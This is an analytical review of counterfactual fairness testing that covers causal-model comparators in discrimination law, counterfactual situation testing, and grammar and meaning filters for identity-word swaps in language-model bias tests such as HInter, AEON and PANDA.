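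A predictor that uses nothing influenced by the protected attribute satisfies the definition automatically. Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex affect all the academic measures, so they predicted from the background factors alone. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used every feature, 0.918 for one that used the ε terms, and 0.929 for one that used inferred knowledge. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but its predictions still shifted when the researchers changed a student's race and recomputed the effects. Changing a student's sex hardly shifted them, because sex has almost no influence on grades or test scores in the fitted causal model.

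These results depend on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues assumed that their model of knowledge was true and used it to generate the counterparts. A predictor built on the same model would pass the test by construction, whether or not the model describes real students.

### Two kinds of comparator

A court hearing a discrimination claim compares the complainant with a comparator, who may be real or hypothetical. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) distinguish two kinds of comparator. The *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute, as in the plain flip. The *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") comparator also differs in whatever the attribute has affected.

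In an example that illustrates the difference, a university refuses tenure to Clara, a researcher who has published 12 papers. It also refused Mike, who published 12, so comparing the two gives no evidence of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's output more than men's. If the extra reduction is about six papers, Clara should be compared with Vincent, who published 18 and received tenure.

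Formally, let x be the complainant's features, a her protected attribute, x′ the comparator's features, d a measure of distance and ε, this time, a small tolerance. The comparator must belong to the other group and satisfy one of these conditions:

- *ceteris paribus*: d(x, x′) ≤ ε;
- *mutatis mutandis*: d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε.

Here, g is the procedure that rebuilds the complainant as a member of the other group, which could be the three steps above or another generative model. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that choosing a comparator is a normative decision about which people count as similar, and they do not say that either one is correct in general.

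### Two lending rules that give opposite results

Suppose a woman earns 45 (in thousands) and a causal model estimates that her male counterpart would earn 55. Rule A approves anyone with an income of at least 50. Rule B has the same threshold but first adds 10 to a woman's income.

| | The woman | Only sex changed | Rebuilt male counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| **Rule A** | 45, refused | 45, refused | 55, approved |
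| **Rule B** | 55, approved | 45, refused | 55, approved |

The repair creates a finding of discrimination under Rule A and removes one under Rule B. Rule A does not use sex, so changing sex alone does not affect the decision, but the rebuilt counterpart gets a loan that the woman does not. Under Rule B, changing sex alone turns an approval into a refusal, because a man who earns 45 gets no bonus. The rebuilt counterpart gets the same decision as the woman, because the bonus exactly cancels the pay gap.

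Whether the repair corrects an error depends on how a valid pair is defined. If a valid pair must include the effects of sex on pay, the plain flip produced a false negative for Rule A and a false positive for Rule B. If it must hold income fixed, the plain flip was right about both rules and the repair made both results wrong. Under either definition, Rule B treats men and women with the same income differently, and a tester who looked only at the rebuilt pair would miss this.

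Kusner and colleagues would accept a rule like B. They describe an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else, so an insurer that uses only the colour of the car will overcharge them. Adding race as an input to a linear model solves the problem, because the model can then subtract the part of the preference that comes from race. Removing the protected attribute from a model can therefore make it less fair by this definition.

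The results for both rules also depend on the estimated pay gap, and a modest error in the causal model would reverse them. If the male counterpart would earn 49 instead of 55, Rule A refuses both people, while Rule B approves the woman and refuses the man.

### Comparing groups around each person

One pair may not represent a general pattern, and courts often want evidence that rules out chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, therefore surround each member of the pair with similar people from the data. To test a woman's claim, the method:

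1. builds her male counterpart with the causal model;
2. finds the k women most similar to her;
3. finds the k men most similar to her counterpart;
4. subtracts the refusal rate among the men from the rate among the women and puts a confidence interval around the difference.

Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where it finds the k men most similar to the woman herself. If p₁ is the refusal rate among the women and p₂ the rate among the men, the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval is

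(p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k]

A difference in refusal rates counts as statistically significant if its lower limit is above zero. If the lender refuses 12 of 15 women and 6 of 15 men, the difference is 0.40 and the lower limit is 0.13, so it is significant.

This formula is unreliable for small groups. If the lender refuses three of 15 women and none of 15 men, the lower limit is 0.03, which again counts as significant. But if three refusals were distributed at random among those 30 people, all three would go to women about 11% of the time. When the lender refuses every woman and accepts every man, the interval has zero width. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that exact methods exist for small samples but use this formula in their experiments. The interval also leaves out any uncertainty about the causal model, so a wrong counterpart can produce a highly significant result.

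### Simulated loans and real law students

The first experiment uses 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The simulation lowers women's salaries by $15,000 on average and also reduces their account balances. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. Its rule does not use sex, but it approves about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. (The paper gives 13.5% and 40%, which are shares of all applicants.)

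The second experiment uses the law school survey with an admission rule that Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote themselves. The rule gives GPA a weight of 0.6 and the LSAT score a weight of 0.4, and admits 2.3% of the students. Because the GPA scale ends at 4 and the LSAT scale at 48, the LSAT score affects admission far more than it would if both were on the same scale.

The table shows how many possible victims of discrimination each method identified with k = 15, with the number of significant cases in brackets. Counterfactual situation testing has two versions, depending on whether the complainant and her counterpart count as members of their groups. Under counterfactual fairness, a person is a case if the rule refuses them but would accept their rebuilt counterpart.

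| Method | Loans, sex | Law school, race | Law school, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, pair left out | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, pair included | 420 (272) | 286 (244) | 99 (54) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (241) | 231 (190) | 56 (20) |

In the loan experiment, the causal comparison found about five times as many cases as ordinary situation testing. A large number was expected, because the data had a built-in penalty against women and the causal model contained the same penalty. The result shows that the method can detect a disadvantage that the tester already knows how to describe.

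The 55 cases from ordinary situation testing are more surprising, because the bank's rule gives the same decision to any man and woman with the same salary and balance. A test with exact matches would have found none, but these matches were inexact. In these cases, the women's groups had an average score of about $224,800, just below the threshold, and the men's groups averaged about $227,900, just above it. The same method identified 45 women whom the bank seemed to favour. Both counts probably result from imperfect matching near the threshold.

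The causal version also produces odd cases. With the pair included, it found 44 more women in the loan data than counterfactual fairness did. Alvarez and Ruggieri present these as discrimination by a model that is counterfactually fair. But in these cases both the women's and the men's groups were above the threshold on average, so many of the 44 women probably received the loan. The method had detected that the bank refused some women slightly below them. That may be useful evidence of a pattern, but "individual discrimination" is a strange term for the treatment of a woman who got the loan.

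The paper's own example is also less clear than it looks, because the bank would refuse both applicants. The woman has a salary of $35,000, and the paper gives her balance as both $7,048 and $7,948. Neither balance brings her score close to the threshold. Her male counterpart has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, so his score is about $120,000, which is also too low.

For law students, the results differ between race and sex. Race has a strong effect in the causal model, and the causal comparison found many more cases than ordinary situation testing did. For sex, the two methods found almost the same number of cases, but more were significant under ordinary situation testing (57) than under the causal comparison (43). This fits the earlier finding that sex has little effect on grades or LSAT scores in this causal model, which makes a woman's rebuilt counterpart almost identical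 to her. Many of the cases may again come from imperfect matching.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested the roughly 1,800 non-white women in the survey. The method with the pair left out found eight cases when they required separate evidence of discrimination by race and by sex, and 130 when they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute. They conclude that a law which recognises only the separate claims will miss intersectional discrimination, which arises from the combination. In the additional cases, however, the average refusal rates were 93% and 23% in the comparison by race, and 96% and 94% in the comparison by sex, so most of these women would probably have had a good claim based on race alone.

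### Disagreement about the causal model

Experts may disagree about which arrows belong in a causal graph, and data can settle only part of the disagreement. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can produce the same observable data, even if researchers could experiment on every variable. Researchers can learn from a survey that two groups' average scores differ by seven points, but not what a particular student would have scored as a member of the other group, because nobody observes the same student in both.

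A mistaken arrow does little damage in CausalFT's search, but in a causal comparison it changes the counterpart and can change the verdict. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that before testers can apply the definition, they have to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) shows that the choice has practical consequences. It considers different starting conditions instead of intervening on race, and on the law school data its criteria can favour different models than Kusner and colleagues' definition does.

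Recent work tries to make the uncertainty visible:

- *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) collects many graphs that respect what the tester is sure of, such as arrows that must or must not exist. It audits the model across all of them and reports how reliable the result is.
- *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes up cases in which the data and the graph do not determine a single answer. Partial identification means calculating the range of answers that remain possible.
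- *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a finding. In one example, the lower confidence limit for the harm was still about 0.21 at the strongest setting tested, well above the compliance threshold of 0.05.

A range of answers reflects uncertainty better than a single number, but it may be too wide to decide a case. In the lending example, if the man's income could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 56, the test could not settle the verdict on either rule.

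Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the people involved should agree on a causal model, and whether the model is literally true matters less to them. Agreement may be possible when a regulator sets a standard in advance. It seems much less likely in a lawsuit over Rule A, where the bank benefits from a small estimate of the pay gap and the complainant benefits from a large one.

### Effects that may justify a decision

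Even when the causal model is undisputed, some effects of the protected attribute may be legitimate grounds for a decision. In the 1970s, for example, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to enter. An applicant fully rebuilt with the other sex might have chosen a different department, and whether the university should be held responsible for that choice is a moral question.

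Path-specific fairness lets the tester mark some paths through the graph as unfair and recompute only the effects that travel along them. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the calculation. The tester goes through the features in causal order, using the new value of the attribute along the unfair paths and the person's actual value along the rest. At one extreme, every path is unfair and the result is counterfactual fairness. At the other, only the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision is unfair, so every other feature keeps its value and the result is the plain flip.

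The choice of paths can change the test result for Rule A. Suppose 4 of the 10 points in the pay gap arise because women work in different occupations, and 6 because employers pay them less for the same work. If only unequal pay is unfair, the male counterpart keeps the woman's occupation and earns 51, so he is approved under Rule A and the test detects discrimination. If only the difference in occupation is unfair, he earns 49 and the test detects none. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) uses nested counterfactuals for such cases. In the first case, the counterpart's income is what the woman would earn if she were a man but had the occupation she has as a woman.

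Unfair effects can also pass into features that seem legitimate. A bank may have good reason to consider savings, but a woman whose employer underpaid her has had less to save. Keeping her savings fixed would leave part of the effect of unequal pay in the comparison. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) therefore corrects features like savings for the effects that reach them through an unfair path.

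Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, would let a regulator decide which variables are allowed. A bank could ask permission to use "allowed variables", such as salary, and would have to show a business necessity for each. The regulator would then hold the allowed variables fixed, change the protected attribute and check that the bank's decision stayed the same. If salary is allowed, Rule A passes. Chockler and Halpern admit that decisions about which variables to allow will be contentious. For example, a state government may prefer graduates of prestigious universities because they have performed best in the past, although this disadvantages Black applicants.

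Chockler and Halpern also describe a proxy that a test using rebuilt applicants could miss. A bank's system might infer from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences those holidays, but the bank's model treats them as an input that religion doesn't affect. Changing the applicant's religion in that model therefore leaves the holidays unchanged, and the test doesn't detect the proxy. They propose that the regulator separately check whether the inputs that are not allowed reveal a protected attribute.

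### Whether the counterpart could exist

The objections so far accept that a causal model could describe what a woman would have been like as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that this makes sense for many of the features testers want to change. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that can be altered while everything else stays the same.

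They begin with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, so a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to these practices and beliefs would wrongly treat them as effects of something separate. One person can remain Catholic without going to Mass. But if no Catholics had ever gone to Mass or had a Pope, the word would mean something else, and a graph that kept "Catholic" fixed while removing Mass and the Pope would no longer describe the same religion.

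They argue that sex as a social category works similarly. In our society, it partly consists of patterns such as more men than women studying mathematics. Removing those patterns changes what being a woman means, so it does not isolate the effect of sex. They add that these patterns explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. A university that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but earlobes do not affect people's standing in society, so the rejection would lack what makes sex discrimination especially serious.

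The value "husband" in the Adult data fits this argument because being male is part of what the word means there. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a much broader claim, extending the argument to careers and choices of subject, which are not linked to sex by definition. One can accept the argument for "husband" and still think that an employer's decisions cause a woman's lower salary.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) had already made a related argument about race. It argued that identifying discrimination requires both an explanation of the social practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that measuring the "effect of race" cannot replace them. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) adds that path-specific methods follow the same logic as simpler causal tests, because they still switch race between Black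 and white at the top of a diagram.

Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three main responses to the problem: focusing on perceived race, treating race as a cluster of components and manipulating those, and giving up counterfactual methods, as Kohler-Hausmann does.

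The focus on perception works well with the plain flip for automated decisions, because a tester can change the sex field in a lender's data without deciding what sex is. This focus is less helpful for building a full counterpart, which requires saying what a woman's salary and savings would be if she were a man.

Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that a correctly specified causal model accounts for the influence of the protected attribute on everything else. This answers the complaint, which Kohler-Hausmann also makes, that testers hold too much fixed, but it doesn't answer the argument against modularity, because a model can recompute every salary and still treat sex as separate from the social facts around it.

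Their practical argument is better, because courts need evidence and Kohler-Hausmann does not offer another way to produce it for thousands of decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a category, but these would inform a moral debate and would not give a tester a second record to run. A tester can take their objection seriously and still use the rebuilt counterpart to estimate how far a decision passes on an existing disadvantage, which claims much less than calling the counterpart "the same woman as a man."

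### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law gives some guidance on which comparator to use. Under European Union law, as Alvarez and Ruggieri explain in *Mutatis Mutandis*, a decision-maker discriminates directly by using the protected attribute itself, and indirectly by following an apparently neutral practice that puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage. In principle, direct discrimination can't be justified, but a defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.

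To look for direct discrimination, a tester needs a comparator who differs only in the protected attribute. Rule B uses sex openly, so a man who earns 45 may have a claim against the bank, and the rebuilt pair would hide the evidence for it. The bank might defend the bonus as positive action, but the plain flip would at least show the difference in treatment.

Rule A raises a question of indirect discrimination. Only the rebuilt pair shows that its income threshold passes on a disadvantage. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed counterfactual situation testing for such cases. A positive result is only *prima facie* evidence, enough to require an answer from the bank. The bank could reply that income predicts repayment, and a court might accept this even if the causal model was correct.

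Models that infer sex from other features are harder to classify. Some legal scholars argue that such a model discriminates directly, even if it never receives sex as an input. Changing only the applicant's recorded sex would not detect this inference. A rebuilt pair might receive different results, but the difference would not show whether the model had inferred the applicant's sex or had only used her income.

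American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. For employment cases, another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes the decision in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, where the question is what the employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". This wording nearly matches the definition of the *ceteris paribus* comparator. Alvarez and Ruggieri's case for the other comparator rests partly on the view that the law should change unequal conditions as well as ensure equal treatment, an aim they regard as specific to the EU. In 2025 they noted that nobody had yet used causal fairness methods outside academic circles, so it is unclear how a court in either place would respond to a rebuilt applicant.

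## HInter: discarding sentences that a word swap has broken

The comparators in the previous sections were records with a separate field for sex or race. In a film review or a court judgment, nouns, adjectives and pronouns indicate a person's identity instead, and replacing one of them can make the sentence ungrammatical. If a model then changes its answer, the cause may be the grammatical error rather than the change in identity.

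*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that swaps identity words automatically and keeps a new text only if its grammar matches the original's. HInter looks for bias by race, gender and "body", a category that includes words such as "cute" and "manly". The developers extracted its dictionary of 116 race words, 230 gender words and 98 body words from annotated social media posts and checked it by hand. The tool makes single swaps, such as "black man" to "white man", and double swaps, such as "black man" to "white woman". If a swap changes the tested model's answer, HInter reports bias. The developers call the bias hidden if the double swap changes the answer but neither single swap does.

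The researchers tested 18 models on 50,000 film reviews and about 164,000 legal texts. Two were general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since overtaken. The other 16 were smaller models trained for the legal tasks, such as finding the topic of a contract clause or predicting which human rights a state had violated.

### How the check works

HInter first splits both texts into sentences and discards the new text if the numbers of sentences differ. A parser then labels every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and with its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, such as subject or object. For each sentence, HInter compares the two lists of parts of speech and then the two lists of relations. If the original sentence has m words and the new one has n, each comparison must satisfy:

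number of mismatches ≤ |m − n|

A one-for-one swap leaves the length unchanged, so the tolerance is zero and a single mismatch discards the whole text. In the paper's example, one text has "his" where the other has "him". The parser labels "his" as a possessive pronoun and "him" as a personal pronoun, so the lists differ and the new text fails. Swapping words with a dictionary can easily cause this error because "her" can correspond to either word. A program that always turns "her" into "him" changes "lost her job" into "lost him job".

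Replacing "man" with "disabled man" adds a word, so the tolerance rises to one:

| Sentence | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man sang | determiner | noun | verb | |
| The disabled man sang | determiner | adjective | noun | verb |

The lists first differ at the second word. HInter counts this as one mismatch and skips an extra word in the longer sentence. After that, the verbs match. One mismatch is within the tolerance, so the text passes.

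Matching labels do not guarantee correct grammar. "A British actor" and "a Asian actor" have the same labels, so HInter would probably keep the second. It would probably also keep "the woman lost his wallet" as a version of "the man lost his wallet". That sentence is grammatical, but the wallet now seems to belong to someone else.

### What HInter discarded

HInter discarded 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts and kept some three million. Length explains part of this, because a swapped word may occur in many sentences of a legal text, and one failed sentence is enough to discard the whole text. If each changed sentence independently had a 90% chance of passing, a text with 20 of them would pass only 12% of the time. The dictionary probably contributes too. HInter made about 600 versions of each original on average, so many words must have had a long list of replacements, some of which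 will not have fitted the grammar.

Among the double swaps that passed, 14.61% changed a model's answer, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 7.1% for GPT-3.5 and 3.5% for Llama 2 on film reviews, and 91.0% and 89.6% respectively on European Union laws. The laws task has a model choose several topics from a list of 100, and HInter counts any change in the selection as bias. GPT-3.5 also did poorly on this task, with an F1 score of about 31%. A model that changes its answer this often is probably just unstable, and might also change it if someone altered a date.

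Instability could also account for some of the hidden bias, which made up 16.62% of the errors from double swaps. Two swaps disturb a text more than one does, so some answers would change only after the second swap even if neither word had anything to do with identity.

### Errors that count as false by definition

The developers' main claim for the check is that it saves people from inspecting about ten false errors for every real one. To support this, they also ran the discarded legal texts through the 16 specialised models. The discarded texts produced 7,604,247 (90.71%) of the 8,383,471 changed answers, and the kept texts produced the rest.

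Souani and colleagues count all of those 7.6 million as false positives and the remaining 779,224 as true positives. Neither count is based on human labels. They mention assessing samples of the tool's results by hand but do not give an error rate. The tenfold figure therefore measures how many changed answers HInter discarded, not how often it was right to discard them.

A comparison with random deletion shows how little the figure says about accuracy. A filter that discarded 97.58% of the texts at random would remove about 97.58% of the changed answers as well. By the same definition, its makers could claim to have removed 40 false positives for every true one, whereas HInter removed only ten. The texts that HInter kept seem to have changed the models' answers about four times as often as the texts it discarded. If broken grammar were causing most of the errors, one would expect the opposite.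 (The two percentages do not cover quite the same texts, because only the first includes film reviews, and a different mix of tasks among the kept texts may explain some of the gap.)

Scores from Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, provide some independent evidence that the discarded texts are worse on average. In samples of about 68,000 kept and 67,000 discarded legal texts, the kept ones scored 79.50%, slightly above their originals, and the discarded ones scored 73.40%, five points below their originals. These averages don't show how many of the discarded texts are broken, because the drop could come from small errors in nearly all of them or serious damage to only a few.

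### What people found when they read the failures

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did judge reported failures by hand in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They study metamorphic testing in general, where a tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks for that effect. Counterfactual fairness tests are a special case.

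They collected 191 rules of this kind from 44 papers, leaving out papers that dealt only with fairness, and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In about 561,000 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. One of the 191 rules swaps gendered words, but it was not among the 36.

The three researchers divided 967 of the failures among themselves and judged 62% to be real. (Their introduction instead gives 937 failures and about 60%.) They took three failures from each combination of model, task and rule, so rare kinds of failure count as much as common ones. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all failures that are real.

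The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For example, a rule that introduces a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms arose when the program compared the outputs. For instance, it treated "son" and "successor" as different answers when a model was asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are correct.

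Repeating a test does not expose a faulty input. Cho and colleagues ran the failing tests nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures. This makes sense because a broken sentence stays broken in every run, while a model's own mistakes may vary. A fairness tester who keeps only repeatable failures could therefore end up with a higher share of bad pairs.

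These results also make HInter's 91% look doubtful. The highest false alarm rate that Cho and colleagues list from 15 earlier studies is 57%. HInter's definition of a false positive probably explains much of the difference, though its swaps may also be cruder than the edits in those studies, and legal texts are long.

### Grammatical sentences with a different meaning

The errors that HInter counts as true are also uncertain. One of its published cases starts from a review of *The Aristocats* that calls the film "so funny and cute" and says that not many people have seen it. HInter changed "cute" to "manly" and "people" to "non-masculine people". GPT-3.5 classified the review as positive in its original form and after either change alone, but as negative after both changes. The developers therefore list the case as hidden intersectional bias.

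"Cute" and "manly" are both adjectives and play the same role in the sentence, so the swap passes the check. The altered review still praises the film, so GPT-3.5 probably made a mistake. But neither word describes a person here, so it is hard to say which group of people the mistake disadvantages. The case is better evidence of an unstable classifier than of bias.

In another case, the review says that British moviegoers will recognise an actor from Cannon and Ball, a British comedy duo. HInter changed "British" to "Pakistani" and, elsewhere in the review, "people" to "trans women". GPT-3.5's answer changed from negative to positive. These words do refer to groups of people, but the new claim about Pakistani audiences is much less likely to be true. That should not affect the sentiment of the review, but in a task such as fact-checking, the same swap might well change the correct answer.

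### Checks of meaning

Testers tried to filter texts by meaning before HInter existed. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge 500 failures reported by general testing tools, and found that the edit had changed the correct answer in 44% of them. The AEON filter represents words as lists of numbers and uses them to score how similar the original and edited texts are. The few words around the edit determine 30% of this score, because the unchanged words in a long text would otherwise hide the difference. A second score measures how natural the edited text is.

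One test case changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "terrible" one. Both words are adjectives, so a check like HInter's would probably accept the swap. AEON scored the new text 0.22 for naturalness, just above its minimum of 0.21, but 0.58 for similarity, far below the 0.87 it required for reviews. Filtering reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%, but these rates alone don't show how many real failures the filter also removed.

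Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use entailment instead of similarity. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The Welsh actor was late" entails "the actor was late", but not the other way round, because the second sentence leaves out the nationality. A trained model estimates the probability of entailment in each direction, and the filter uses the lower one:

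score(x, x′) = min[P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)]

Taking the lower value catches edits that add information as well as those that remove it. The new text must also be reasonably fluent. Chen and Besenk use GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how unpredictable each text is. They reject the new text if its average unpredictability per word, on a logarithmic scale, is more than 0.3 higher than the original's.

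They tested models that classify film reviews, news stories and software bug reports, so this is also general testing rather than fairness testing. With one model, deleting an influential word from film reviews changed the classification in 17.57% of attempts, but in only 1.71% when the altered text also had to pass both filters.

Chen and Besenk then paid people to judge whether the altered texts kept their original answers. The results for the entailment filter cover 297 texts:

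| | People said the answer was unchanged | People said the answer had changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter accepted the text** | 179 | 10 |
| **Filter rejected the text** | 66 | 42 |

(The paper's headings for false positives and false negatives seem to be the wrong way round. The counts here follow its stated precision of 94.7%.)

The filter was more reliable when it accepted texts than when it rejected them. Of the 189 texts it accepted, 179 had kept their answers, but so had 66 of the 108 it rejected. If Chen and Besenk had treated every rejected text as invalid, as Souani and colleagues did, people would have disagreed with them about most of those texts. HInter uses a different filter, so its error rate may not be the same, but these results show why someone needs to read a sample of the texts a filter rejects.

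Some of the accepted texts are also odd. The entailment filter requires a score of only 0.08, which Chen and Besenk chose because the number of surviving failures stopped falling steeply there. In one of their illustrative examples, "a fresh perspective" becomes "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its entailment score is 0.65 and its rise in surprise is 0.25, so it passes both filters, although many readers would say the praise has turned into criticism.

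### Why fairness tests need a different check of meaning

A fairness tester can't use these filters unchanged, because changing someone's identity changes the meaning of a sentence. AEON gives replacing "British action" with "Welsh action" as an example of an edit that alters the meaning. This is sensible for general testing, since the two phrases make different claims, but in a fairness test the edit is an ordinary swap of nationality. Two-way entailment has the same problem. "The British actor was late" does not entail "the Pakistani actor was late", so a strict filter would reject the pairs that the tester needs.

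Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. They describe fairness tests as checking that outputs stay the same under "semantically neutral transformations". An identity swap is neutral only in the narrower sense that it should not matter for the task. They also warn that test rules that are too strong cause false alarms, while rules that are too weak miss failures.

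One possible solution is to replace the identity words in both texts with the same placeholder before comparing them. "The British actor" and "the Pakistani actor" would both become "the [nationality] actor", and the filter would check only for other changes. This would catch a rewrite that also made the actor late, for instance. But it would not catch the *Aristocats* case, because HInter's dictionary lists "cute" and "manly" as identity words, and the placeholder would hide the difference. The tester would first have to check that each word refers to a person in that sentence.

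### Whose texts the filters discard

A strict filter may remove texts about some groups more often than texts about others. Souani and colleagues report that longer texts and double swaps fail their check more often, but they do not break the results down by group. The higher failure rate for double swaps is awkward because double swaps are the main purpose of the tool. Double swaps produced 6.9 million of the 7.6 million changed answers that HInter discarded. If many of those texts were sound, most of the lost evidence concerned people described by two attributes at once.

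A parser may also mislabel an identity word that was rare in its training data, and when the tolerance is zero, the filter discards the text because of that one wrong label.

When the swapped word is a pronoun, a grammar check can even keep the wrong sentence and discard the correct one. Suppose a tester replaces "he" with "they" in "he is tired", to describe a person who uses "they". A plain word swap produces "they is tired", which has the same labels as the original and would probably pass. The correct version, "they are tired", would fail because the parser gives "is" and "are" different labels. The surviving tests about people who use "they" would then contain a grammatical mistake that the tests about men and women do not, and any difference in the model's answers might come from that mistake.

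Fluency filters may work against groups that people seldom write about. If a filter allows surprise to rise by an average of 0.3 per word, the total for a ten-word sentence can rise by 3. A single replacement reaches this limit when it is about 20 times less likely than the original word (e³ ≈ 20), assuming the other words remain as predictable as before. GPT-2 was trained on web text, so it probably assigns lower probabilities to the names of rarely mentioned groups. A swap from a commonly mentioned group to a rarely mentioned one might then fail in a short review, while the reverse swap passed. In a 100-word text, the same replacement would raise the average by only 0.03. Chen and Besenk did not test identity swaps, so the size of this effect is unknown.

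HInter's code and data are public, so a tester could compare rejection rates for each swapped word here too, then have people read some of the discarded texts for the words with the highest rates. If most of those texts were sound, the filter would be at fault. If most were broken, the tester would still have too few texts about the groups those words describe, and would need to rewrite the sentences instead of discarding them.

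## Sentences rewritten so that the whole text fits the new identity

HInter discards a text that a word swap has broken. A tester can instead rewrite the text so that every reference to the person fits the new identity. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) introduced PANDA, the first large collection of such rewrites. Crowdworkers changed the gender, race or age of someone in a passage, producing 98,583 pairs of English texts. The researchers then trained a language model on the pairs to rewrite new passages in the same way.

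### Words that have to change together

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess summaries of loan applications, and a tester wants a male version of this one:

> Emma Reed runs a bakery. Her mother taught her the trade and still helps on Saturdays. "My daughter is the better baker," she says. Ms Reed is asking for a loan of $20,000.

The table compares a correct rewrite with the output of a simple word list. The list always replaces "her" with "his", "she" with "he", "mother" with "father" and so on, and it contains no names.

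| Original word | Person it refers to | Correct rewrite | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | applicant | Daniel | Emma |
| Her (mother) | applicant | His | His |
| mother | mother | mother | father |
| (taught) her | applicant | him | his |
| daughter | applicant | son | son |
| she (says) | mother | she | he |
| Ms | applicant | Mr | Mr |

The list gets four of the seven words wrong. A grammar check would probably catch "taught his the trade", but changing the mother to a father is grammatical, and it leaves the pair differing in the sex of two people. To avoid this, a rewriter has to work out who each word refers to. It also has to keep the surname, the bakery and the size of the loan unchanged.

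Real tools make the same mistakes. Qian and colleagues give the example of a woman who kisses her friend's cheek and slides in next to her. AugLy, a rule-based tool, wrote "him friends cheek" and turned the friend into a man as well. TextFlint, a similar tool, changed nothing. The model trained on PANDA changed only the woman's gender.

Words with more than one meaning are another problem. A list that swaps "white" and "black" will also alter a description of a chess game. Some lists therefore leave out both words, so testers who use those lists can't compare Black and white people by naming their race.

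### How people chose and rewrote the passages

The PANDA passages come from novels, film reviews, Wikipedia and collections of test questions for language models. A program first scored each passage to find those most likely to mention someone's identity:

score = (m₀ · named entities + m₁ · words on the list) / length

The list had 785 terms, including first names, and m₀ and m₁ are adjustable weights. Passages with high scores went to crowdworkers, 524 of whom took part over five months. A different person carried out each of three stages:

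1. Mark the words that reveal gender, race or age.
2. State which group each marked word refers to.
3. Rewrite the passage for a new group, changing every reference to that person and as little else as possible.

The project avoided changing words such as "surgeon" and "pink", which are only statistically associated with gender.

About 70% of the rewrites change gender, about 15% change race and about 15% change age. The trained model receives a passage, one word in it and a target group, and rewrites the whole passage. Its versions differed from the human ones by 5.2 words on average, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint. This comparison somewhat favours the trained model because it had learnt from rewrites produced by the same project.

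### Errors in the rewrites

Four experts audited 300 of the human rewrites, with two experts reading each one. The figures below include every problem that either expert noted, and one rewrite could have several.

| Problem | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Changed a fact about the world | 44.7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect change of identity | 25.7% |
| Unsuitable word marked in the first stage | 18.7% |
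| Typing errors or unnatural wording | 18.0% |
| Left unchanged by mistake | 3.7% |

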